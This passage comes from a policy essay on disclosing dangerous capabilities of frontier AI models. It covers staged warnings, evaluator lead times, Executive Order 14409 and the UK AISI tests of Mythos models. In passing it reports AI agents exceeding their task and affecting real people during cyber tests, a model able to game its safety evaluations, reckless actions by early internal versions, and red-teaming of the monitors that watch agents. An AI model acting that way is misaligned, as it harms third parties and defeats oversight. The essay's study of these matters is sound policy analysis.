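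The harm to competitors is plausible but hard to measure. Nolan noted that an exemption could help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles. Accounts of who saw the rules also differ. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had largely excluded smaller and open-source developers, while *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a variety of smaller companies attended the August meeting.

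The critics' case is stronger when they distinguish the rules from the tests. In Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who is sceptical of AI regulation, said the government may have good reason to classify its benchmark but none to hide "how the program works". Bank supervisors also keep their grades secret, but Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that auditors outside the bank need to understand how regulators define a violation.

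Outsiders might also improve the rules. According to press reports, the rules barred a company's own employees from using a model once the government had it for review. The AI researcher John Schulman pointed out that this could push companies to run earlier, less safe versions internally. He was working from leaked details. If the full text had been public, other people might have found more problems, or found that this one did not exist.

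Published criteria would also make test decisions more informative. If people knew what makes a model a covered frontier model, the designation would be a warning. Without the criteria, they cannot tell whether a 30-day delay means testers found something alarming or the company was following a routine.

### What publicity gives to attackers

The strongest objection to public warnings is still that they help attackers, who often need less time to act than defenders do. A public warning helps only if it speeds up protection by more days than it speeds up the attack. In the earlier invented example, a server owner who hears on day 30 finishes repairs on day 104. A public warning on day 10 would let the owner finish 20 days sooner, on day 84. But if the same warning let attackers start 25 days sooner, the owner would be five days worse off.

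The objection is also about false alarms. A tester who has warned ten companies by mistake can call all ten to retract the warning, but a mistaken public warning keeps circulating after its author has withdrawn it.

Supporters of public warnings reply that a developer can describe a capability without describing the method, as Anthropic did in April. Its announcement gave hospitals a reason to install updates faster and check their backups. Schneier on Security calls for this kind of openness, with independent audits and mandatory publication of overall performance figures, but not general access to the model. The Office of Senator Britt released a letter in which a bipartisan group of senators compared system cards to nutrition labels, which list what is in a food without giving the recipe. A developer can also state its uncertainty in a public warning, and other experts can correct the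 warning openly.

This works well for figures such as a false-alarm rate, which would let outsiders judge Mythos Preview without exposing any flaws. It works less well when outsiders want to check the result themselves, because the transcripts that would convince a sceptical researcher may also show an attacker what to type. If the developer removes the details, the warning becomes harder to check and less useful, because a server owner learns that servers are in danger but not which one to repair first.

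Even a bare description can prompt attackers to start searching. The security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that were already public, according to Schneier on Security. Criminals could try the same. With chemical weapons, disclosing a capability may be no different from disclosing the method, because a weapons programme that learned a model had solved a particular step in making a nerve agent would know which step to ask about and which model to ask.

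## The case for telling some first and everyone later

Under staged disclosure, the people who can reduce a danger hear about it first, and the public hears later, on a set schedule or in less detail. Supporters agree that software maintainers should learn of a flaw before criminals do, and that a warning should also reach people who aren't on any notification list. The promise to tell the public later makes this a distinct position. If that promise has no date, the public is no better off than under a confidential warning.

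### Two proposals from 2024

Most of the early work went into the private stages. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 experts and adapted the software industry's vulnerability embargoes to AI. Their scheme lets anyone who tests a model report a danger, whether they are the developer, a hired evaluator such as METR, a government tester or an independent researcher. The trigger is evidence that a model makes chemical, biological or nuclear weapons much easier for non-experts to build, automates powerful cyberattacks, or deceives its overseers to escape control.

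These triggers came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and many of the experts found such definitions too vague. One official might take "high" severity to mean about ten expected deaths, and another a thousand or more. Several experts also worried about slow growth, since a trigger based on a sudden jump will miss many small ones. Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* has since made a similar case for a mechanism that combines weak signals from the leading companies.

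Reports would go to a coordinator, preferably a government office, which would sort them by type and urgency and pass them to "defenders", meaning government agencies, AI companies and others who can act, such as cloud providers and companies that make DNA to order. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would lead on reports about hacking, and the health department on those about biological weapons. A report would include the results of every dangerous-capability test and the developer's planned safeguards, but leave out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques, which thieves could use to build a competing system.

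O'Brien and colleagues estimated that a coordinator with 15 staff could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year for about $8 million. That is cheap, but the estimate covers only reports about capabilities, and a single capability can turn up thousands of flaws. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws that its models found in open-source software to 680 projects, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). An office of 15 could have told defenders about the models, but it could hardly have sorted the flaws too.

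The scheme aims to give defenders "maximal time" before a capability becomes public, but it includes no step for telling the public. In one of its worked examples, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. CISA confirms the finding, and agencies use the model to find and repair flaws, but no one tells the public then or later. A year later, a hostile state attacks with a similar model and achieves little.

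*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report directly to three groups, without a coordinator, and that each group receive information suited to its role. Governments would get everything, including plans for future training runs. Other developers and independent experts would get information about test results, accidents, near misses and safeguards, but not commercial secrets. A developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own. The paper leaves open when reports would be due. It could be a set number of days before release, or when a model crosses a risk threshold, which is harder to define.

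The public receives nothing directly under Kolt and colleagues' proposal either. But the independent experts it includes, who work in universities and civil society, would see the evidence without having a model to sell or a policy to defend. If a developer later published a summary, they could judge whether it was fair.

Later proposals added institutions and public rules. IAPS's *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security* proposed that Congress make the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, the coordinator. After Mythos, War on the Rocks published a proposal for an AI threat fusion centre, on the grounds that government and industry have no established way to share information about biological risks. Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, wants a public framework for early access to models with strong hacking skills.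 It would state who is eligible, among other things, without revealing sensitive details. METR's 2025 call for policies on disclosing the capabilities of unreleased models comes closest to adding the stage of public disclosure that both 2024 proposals lack.

### How to remove dangerous detail

A developer can publish a capability level without the method. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a test in which Anthropic's models attacked roughly a thousand open-source projects. They graded each result from tier 1, a simple crash, to tier 5, complete control of the program. Two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each reached tier 3 once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten fully patched programs. Publishing these results shows readers how large the jump was without revealing to attackers which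 ten programs to try.

Levels can work for weapons too, if they are broad. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview uses two thresholds. The first is significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. The second is help to stronger teams in making new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. The company found it hard to be confident about whether the model had passed the first, and judged that it had not passed the second. Each threshold covers so many steps that a weapons programme would learn little about which step to ask the model for help with.

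Readers who are given only a risk level, though, depend on one word being correct. In the system card for the next model, Anthropic (2026) first described the alignment risk as "low" in the executive summary, but as "very low" in the relevant section. Until the company corrected the summary on 25 June, anyone who read only that part had the wrong level.

Testers can also publish pooled results from several models without naming them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had shared its findings mainly with government and AI companies for two years (*5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*) before it published an overview on 18 December 2025 (UK government, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines tests of more than 30 models, mostly as charts of the best result so far, and withholds the details of high-risk tasks. In one comparison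 of two models released six months apart, identified only as "Model A" and "Model B", experts needed about 40 times as much effort to get round the second model's safeguards against biological misuse.

Pooled results are better for planning than for warning. The report found that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, it grows eightfold in two years, which helps a hospital decide how quickly it must learn to install patches. But the report covers only models released by October 2025, so it could not alert anyone to an unreleased one. Kolt and colleagues point out that anonymity can also fail when the tests reveal whose model was tested.

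UK AISI did name Mythos Preview when it tested that model. OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reproduces AISI's finding that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, which would take human professionals days. This is much closer to a warning, but it doesn't explain how to carry out the attacks.

Another option is to prepare a public summary alongside a secret version. Anthropic did this when it assessed whether AI was speeding up its own research. By one measure, its models had been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company split the trend. After interviewing staff, Anthropic concluded that human researchers were responsible for the gains. It published the measure and the conclusion but not the research advance that explained them, which it called the evidence it was "least able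 to substantiate publicly". The public knows that external reviewers received more detail, but cannot check the most direct evidence itself.

Anthropic set a limit on how long it would keep software flaws secret. When it published cryptographic hashes of documents about the flaws in April, it promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainer. Its dashboard now reveals each flaw in steps. Before Anthropic tells the maintainer, readers see only the hash and a date. After that, they see how severe the flaw is and when the model found it. Once the deadline passes, the entry names the project and the type of flaw. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays on the list. By November, the list had 7,349 entries.

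### One possible schedule

The timetable below combines the two 2024 proposals with these methods, using invented dates. A developer discovers that its unreleased model can break into a common type of server, and it holds the model back while server owners make repairs. The three-day deadline for the first report follows a US law on cyber incidents that O'Brien and colleagues cite as a precedent. The last date allows Anthropic's 135 days, counted from the report to the maintainers.

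| Day | Who hears | What they hear |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer's testers | The model can break into the servers |
| 3 | The coordinator, government agencies and independent experts | Test results, severity and planned safeguards |
| 7 | The software's maintainers | Each flaw and how to reproduce it |
| 14 | Everyone | The capability level, advice to server owners, a hash of the full report and its release date |
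| 30 | Hospitals, utilities and small banks known to the coordinator | Which software is affected and how to limit the damage |
| 60 | Everyone | The patch and the name of the software |
| 142 | Everyone | The full report, except for steps that independent experts consider too dangerous |

A small hospital that the coordinator has never heard of might need 60 days to repair its servers. It would spend the first 40 finding the servers, testing backups and arranging downtime, none of which requires knowing the flaw. With the public notice, it would start on day 14, be ready by day 54, begin installing the patch on day 60 and finish on day 80. Without the notice, it would start on day 60 and finish on day 120.

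Those 40 days matter because attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from known flaws that many owners had not yet patched. If this takes attackers ten days, they are ready on day 70, and the hospital is exposed for ten days with the notice, compared with 50 without it. The notice would leave the hospital worse off only if it helped attackers strike before day 30, which would be within 16 days of reading a warning that does not name the software.

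Telling some first and everyone later addresses the main worries about publicity. Attackers get no method before the patch exists, the developer's training techniques stay secret, and experts have 11 days to catch a false alarm before everyone hears it. This approach also addresses several complaints about secrecy. The public notice reaches owners nobody could have listed. Two hospitals that share a records system can agree to disconnect it together because both have received the same notice. Journalists and legislators can start asking officials what they have done.

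Outsiders still cannot check the full evidence until day 142, more than four months after the notice. Until then they depend on the independent experts, who can help only if they are free to disagree publicly with the developer.

The timetable also depends on keeping the model away from attackers. O'Brien and colleagues say their scheme works only if attackers do not know that the capability exists, or cannot get a model that has it. A public notice tells attackers that the capability exists, so the scheme then depends on the second condition. If criminals can get similar results from a model that is already public, as Aisle's experiments suggest they sometimes can, day 14 is too late to give much of a head start.

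When a danger can't be fixed with a software patch, something different has to happen on day 60. In the other worked example by O'Brien and colleagues, researchers find that an AI design tool can produce viruses that DNA suppliers' checks would miss. The tool's developer, government agencies and the suppliers have perhaps six to 12 months before many others can build a similar tool, and they use that time to improve the checks. The full report could follow once the new checks work. If nobody can put such a barrier in place, it is never safe to publish the method, and the public should get only the notice.

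### Who decides when the secret ends

The party holding a secret usually decides when to reveal it. Anthropic's 135-day period, for example, starts only when the company reports a flaw. By November its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and it had reported 13% of them. Anthropic says the delay arises because human experts check each finding, and that some confirmed flaws are also waiting because of limited capacity. This explanation is reasonable, since thousands of unchecked reports would burden the volunteers who maintain free software. But outsiders cannot tell whether flaws remain unreported because of a backlog or because the company is reluctant to report them.

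The company was also free to decide whether to release the model. It wrote that its safety policy had not required it to hold back Mythos Preview, and this was the first time it had published a system card without making the model generally available. A different company might have withheld both. Giving the decision to a government does not ensure disclosure, as the White House's refusal to publish its testing framework shows.

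Supporters of staged disclosure can reply that the delay should be counted from discovery, and that the holder should have to persuade an independent body, with published reasons, before extending it. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they report in good faith. The same deposit could make it expensive to miss a publication date. Public lists of hashes would also let anyone count the old entries whose documents the company has still not published. Hashes can't show what someone left out of a document, though, so whistleblowers would need legal protection, which O'Brien and colleagues also recommend.

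### Whether a summary is enough to act on

Critics of the Mythos announcement complained less about the staged release than about how little information reached the public. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* called the restricted release in many respects the kind of responsible disclosure researchers had long wanted, but then discussed what the public had not received. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* reported that the word "thousands", which headlines used for the number of flaws, appears only once in the 244-page system card and refers to something else. The card's section on hacking gives no count of new flaws, no breakdown by severity and no false-alarm rate.

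Anthropic's technical post, published the same day, included some of the missing figures, such as the number of reports its contractors had checked. The false-alarm rate came later. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% of them real, so about one in 17 was wrong. That figure slightly overstates the models' performance, because it includes flaws that had already been reported or that maintainers do not intend to fix. Still, it largely resolves Schneier's question about false alarms. A hospital deciding in April how seriously to take the announcement needed an early estimate of that rate, and publishing one would not have helped an attacker.

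A summary can be precise about how to respond while leaving the attack vague. O'Brien and colleagues suggest borrowing a system that CISA uses to rank software flaws, which labels them by what people should do, such as "Track", "Attend" or "Act". Telling owners of a certain kind of server to "Act" reveals almost nothing about how to break in. The technical post ended with advice for defenders, which was probably more useful to most of them than the system card.

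Owners who can run the model on their own systems can find out privately which servers to repair first. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) reports that in August the company made Mythos 5 available in its Claude Security product and set up a $35 million fund for open-source software. This was more than four months after the April announcement, and the tool helps only owners who have someone to run it and repair what it finds.

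## How long the head starts are

All three views depend on how much time early observers have. A small group with six months' notice could repair a lot of software before anyone else heard of the danger, but with three days' notice it could hardly confirm that the danger existed. The invented timetable for staged disclosure gave maintainers 53 days between hearing of a flaw and publishing the patch. The longest dated head start on record for an independent evaluator since mid-2024 is 28 days.

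### Access, testing and briefing

A claim that testers "had three weeks" may refer to when they got the model, how long they worked on it, or when they first heard about it. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 shows how much these can differ. OpenAI gave METR a first version on 10 July 2025 and released the model 28 days later, on 7 August. The evaluation took three weeks, and METR shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. Lead time starts when an observer learns of a capability, so if METR had discovered something alarming only at the end, it would have been six days ahead of the public, even though it had received the model 28 days before release.

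These dates come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which collects the access periods that developers and evaluators have published. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong.

A briefing tells officials about a model but doesn't let them test it. Anthropic briefed senior US officials on what Mythos Preview could do in attack and defence before any outside release, a spokesperson said in heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 with the government for about a month before its launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Neither article gives the date when government testers first ran the model.

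Some observers get neither a model nor a briefing. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The institute reportedly also missed three models that Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

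### The dates on record

The lead times below run from when an observer first had access to a model, or was briefed on it, to the day the public learned of it. The observers include Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio, which tests them on biology.

| Model and public date | Observer | Access or briefing began | Time spent testing | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
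| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Unknown; recruiting began in August 2022 | Unknown | At most about 7 months | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | Early March 2024 | Until late June, after the launch | About 10 weeks | miclchen |
| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | METR | 28 August 2024 | 12 days | 15 days | miclchen |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 September 2024 | 6 days | 9 days | miclchen |
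| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Unknown | About a week | Unknown | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Unknown | At most 7 days | Unknown | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Unknown | 15 days or three weeks | Unknown | miclchen |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 10 July 2025 | Three weeks | 28 days | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | 22 September 2025 | Less than a week | 7 days | miclchen |
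| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | By 13 November 2025 | 8 days | At least 11 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | Unknown | 3 working days | Unknown | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | CAISI | Unknown | Within one week | Unknown | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | 24 January 2026 | Unknown | 12 days | miclchen |
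| Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | Launch partners | Unknown | Several weeks of use | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | US officials | Unknown (briefing) | Unknown | Probably a week or more | heise online |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | UK AISI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | AI Security Institute |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 April 2026 | 8 days | Unknown | miclchen |
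| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June 2026 | METR | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June 2026 | US government | About late May 2026 (preview) | Unknown | About a month | Axios |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | No early access | None | None | Jones |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 22 September 2026 | UK AISI | Reportedly no early access | None | None | Kelly |

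People with early access to a model once had months before its release. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022 and released the model the following March, which left perhaps six months for testing. GPT-4o's red-teamers had about ten weeks before launch, though they worked on a series of unfinished versions. By September 2024, METR was getting one model 15 days before release and another nine days before, and most testing periods with known dates have been about as short since then.

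The time between the end of testing and release was even shorter. METR finished testing both o1 models three days before their release, and UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 ended three or four days before launch. That may be enough time to persuade a developer to postpone a release, but it is far too little for hospitals to patch their servers, even if the testers had permission to warn them.

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluation methods and serious risks. AEF-1, a 2025 evaluation standard, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. METR's access to GPT-5 began 20 business days before release, though miclchen could not establish whether it lasted until release. UK AISI had three business days with Claude Opus 4.6.

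Apollo Research nominally had a version of Opus 4.6 for the 12 days before launch, but produced no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop. METR reported on Mythos 5 in June, but said a more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic. A short test can also miss what a later version can do. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that the version UK AISI tested first had failed to complete.

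The record has gaps that could bias it either way. Many developers arrange outside tests without publishing how long they lasted, and a company that allowed three days has less reason to publish that than one that allowed four weeks. Some published figures are vague. Google described testers' access to Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024 as lasting "a number of weeks". OpenAI put METR's testing time for o3 and o4-mini at 15 days, while METR put it at three weeks. The two figures would agree if OpenAI was counting working days.

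### The 42 days of Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview gave longer head starts, but mainly to Anthropic and the partners it chose. Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable. According to the system card, this worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, to make sure the model would not damage the company's own systems. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. The most capable model in the risk report Anthropic published that month was Claude Opus 4.6, so a careful outside reader was one model behind.

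Selected partners got access next. They had used the model for several weeks by the time of the announcement, so their access probably began in March. News of the model leaked to the press in late March, about a month after staff started using it.

About a week before the launch, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call about AI security with technology company heads, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. They discussed how to respond if AI development began to favour attackers. heise online took this account from CNBC, which relied on two anonymous sources. The account does not establish whether anyone described Mythos Preview to Anthropic's rivals.

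The call shows that officials were dealing with the subject by about 31 March, and they may have known about the model for much longer. Anthropic's spokesperson said the government briefings came before "any external release". If that phrase covers the partners' early use, officials probably knew in March or earlier, but if it means the April launch, they may have had only days' notice.

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. That day, Bessent and Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell called in the heads of the most important US banks to warn them. JPMorganChase was already a launch partner, but banks without early access got the government's warning on the same day that anyone could read about the model online.

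So the 42 days measure how far ahead Anthropic's own staff were. They may overstate that lead, because the system card doesn't date the discovery that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws by itself. Every head start would be another week or two shorter if counted to the leak rather than the announcement. The officials' one documented week might then disappear, since the call took place at about the time of the leak or later.

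Most people waited much longer to use a comparable model. On 9 June, 105 days after internal use began, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to partners. Both were versions of one new model, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos Preview. Fable 5 had safeguards that blocked requests about hacking and, in Anthropic's own apps, passed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Ordinary customers could therefore use most of the new model's abilities, but not the hacking ability that had caused the alarm.

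### Thirty days before what?

Executive Order 14409 is easy to misread as giving the US government 30 days with a model before the public gets it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes the period as up to 30 days "before any wider release". The text in the Federal Register is more specific. Developers may give the government a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and the order does not say how long those partners may have the model before the public does. It doesn't require a public release at all. The government's head start over the public therefore has two parts:

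Government's lead time = days before partners get the model + days from then until the public learns of it

The first part can last from zero to 30 days, because the arrangement is voluntary and 30 days is the maximum. The second part has no limit. Suppose a developer gives the NSA a model on 1 October and gives it to partners on 31 October. If the developer also announces the model on 31 October, the government's lead time is 30 days, even if the public cannot use the model until the following year. If the partners work in secret and the public learns of the model on 30 November, the lead time is 60 days.

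Officials can also learn about a model before the 30 days begin. The order lets a developer ask the government whether a model still "under development" counts as a covered frontier model. The classified test used for that decision could show officials roughly how dangerous the model is well before the formal access period.

A draft of the order that President Trump declined to sign in May set the period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware, and an early unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. In the earlier invented example, analysis, clearance and repairs took 84 days. If attackers could use the capability as soon as the period ended, an owner warned at the start of a 90-day period would finish with six days to spare, while one warned at the start of a 30-day period would finish 54 days late. The partner stage might add time, but a hospital cannot plan around it because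 the order doesn't specify how long that stage lasts.

The release of GPT-5.6 came close to this sequence, although OpenAI started previewing the model with officials in about late May, before Trump signed the order on 2 June. On 24 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to make sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* cites a source who said the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. It also reports that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

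On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and gave it to about 20 companies. Axios reported that the government had approved them, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says only that OpenAI had told the government about their participation. General release followed 13 days later, on 9 July, according to Callahan's *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*.

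Officials thus knew about GPT-5.6 about a month before the public did, and had some form of access to it about six weeks before ordinary users. The 20 companies could use it 13 days before ordinary users but had no comparable lead in knowledge, since anyone could read the system card on 26 June. METR (2026) published its own evaluation the same day.

Nobody outside the process can say whether later models followed the order's timetable. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the testing framework was still secret on 10 September, and no published figures show how many of the 30 days the agencies use.

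### Britain's turn

UK AISI had usually received models late. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

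A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners. That is an argument for confidential warnings that exclude Britain. The official added that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", because the companies were American. If so, American testing must previously have left time for the British to test too. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published on the day of release, reported UK AISI's tests of both hacking skills and safeguards. By September, Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

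The order of testing matters because governments that test one after the other cannot all have a long head start. Suppose UK AISI had received GPT-5.6 only after US officials finished testing it on 26 June. It would have had 13 days with the model before general release, but no lead time, because it would have learned of the model's capabilities on the same day as newspaper readers. Testing at the same time as the Americans would have given it a lead of about a month. Delaying access for other governments also has a security benefit, since each additional institute is another place from which a model or a finding might leak. American officials who have just found a flaw in a military network have a reason to want it fixed before anyone else runs the model.

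The delay probably harmed Britain less than it seemed to. AI agents had acted against real people outside their task during a cyber evaluation that UK AISI reported in August. The institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could resume most of its evaluations only in the week of 1 October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026). For most of September it could not have run the tests for which Mythos 5.1 was the obvious candidate. It could still have studied the model in other ways, and the US official did not give the incident as a reason.

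On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request, so developers could again share unreleased models with UK AISI. The Straits Times, which carried the report, said representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to questions about it. Two days later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the secret framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If the Telegraph was right, UK AISI is allowed to test early again, but it has no agreed place in the order of testing and no minimum number of days.

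### Models that stay inside

A head start can be measured in full only if the public eventually learns about the model, and for some models that may never happen. A company could train a model, use it for its own research and never mention it publicly. Outsiders who knew about the model would then have a head start that never ended, so it could be measured only up to the present. Mythos Preview is not such a case, because Anthropic told the public about it while declining to release it.

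Published averages leave out models that the public has not heard of, because the people compiling them don't know those models exist. The head starts for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 were seven, 11 and 28 days, an average of about 15. If a fourth model had been in use for 200 days and the public still had not heard of it, the average for all four would be at least 61 days and would rise every day. This suggests that the dated record understates how far ahead some people are, particularly developers' employees.

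A model that its developer uses only internally may have no early observers. The 30 days in Executive Order 14409 count back from a planned release to partners, so a developer with no such plan has no date to count from. It can still ask whether its model qualifies as a covered frontier model, but the order does not require it to. Britain has no power to compel developers either, and its AI Security Institute wrote in October that it was not seeking to impose requirements on them.

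The internal period is also when a model can first cause harm. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic described reckless actions by early versions that its staff had been using, and problems that internal use had exposed in the company's safety processes. The public read about both on 7 April. If Anthropic had decided not to announce the model, the incidents might have remained secret. A deadline set by counting from the first day of wide internal use, rather than back from a release, would cover models like this one. Developers already know that date, and Anthropic has published it for Mythos Preview.

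## How much early testers can find out

A head start helps only if the early findings are accurate. If a tester underestimates a model's abilities, the owners of vulnerable servers take no extra precautions, while an overestimate may lead a hospital to take its records system offline unnecessarily. The cases for confidential and for public warnings both depend on how often early tests err in each direction.

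### What testers receive

Most outside testers work through an API (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). This connection lets them send requests to a model on the developer's computers and read its replies. The developer chooses which version of the model testers reach.

Early testers often get a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. UK AISI, for example, used pre-release snapshots of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 to test whether the models would sabotage safety research. A warning based on an unfinished version usually understates the risk, because the model may improve before release. It can also overstate it, if the developer later trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Testing the final version solves this only until the next update, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that companies frequently update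 their systems without giving outsiders a chance to reassess them.

What early testers can find out depends as much on the safeguards as on the version. A tester who has safeguards switched on may report that a model refuses to plan an attack, and miss what it would do for a criminal who got round them. With safeguards off, the tester sees the model's full ability, which most customers will never have. UK AISI tested Mythos 5 with internet access and without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to public models such as Fable 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is a fair warning about what could happen if someone stole the model, but it would exaggerate the danger from an ordinary Fable 5 account.

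Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A tester who can read the raw text may find plans to cheat or speculation about whether the task is a test. Without that text, a refusal prompted by suspicion looks the same as any other refusal. Some developers also examine the activity inside the network, which an API normally doesn't show.

Testers can fill gaps with the developer's own results, but they then repeat any mistakes in them. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, so they could check its reasoning but not repeat its experiments. Even evaluators who run experiments can answer only the questions those experiments address. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks to find out whether the model would dramatically speed up AI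 research at Anthropic. METR did not try to assess whether the model's intentions were good or bad, so its report is not evidence that they were good.

Testers also learn little from an API about how a company uses the model internally. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised independent evaluators access similar to what employees have.

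More access does not guarantee a clear answer. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with unusually high access found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what it meant.

### Britain's two tests of Mythos Preview

UK AISI's first published test of Mythos Preview's hacking skills had two parts. In the first, the model had to break into a target and retrieve hidden data, an exercise known as capture the flag. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

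The other part was closer to a real attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network in which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from initial reconnaissance to full control. UK AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

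UK AISI's caveats suggest that its tests could overstate or understate the model's abilities. The simulated networks were easier to attack than many real targets because they had no human defenders, lacked common security tools and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. But UK AISI also capped the text the model could process in each attempt at 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Performance was still rising at the cap, so an attacker who could pay for more might get further. UK AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in, but a small business could act on even that narrow finding.

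Ten attempts is also a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 50% has about a one-in-six chance of succeeding in three or fewer of ten attempts.

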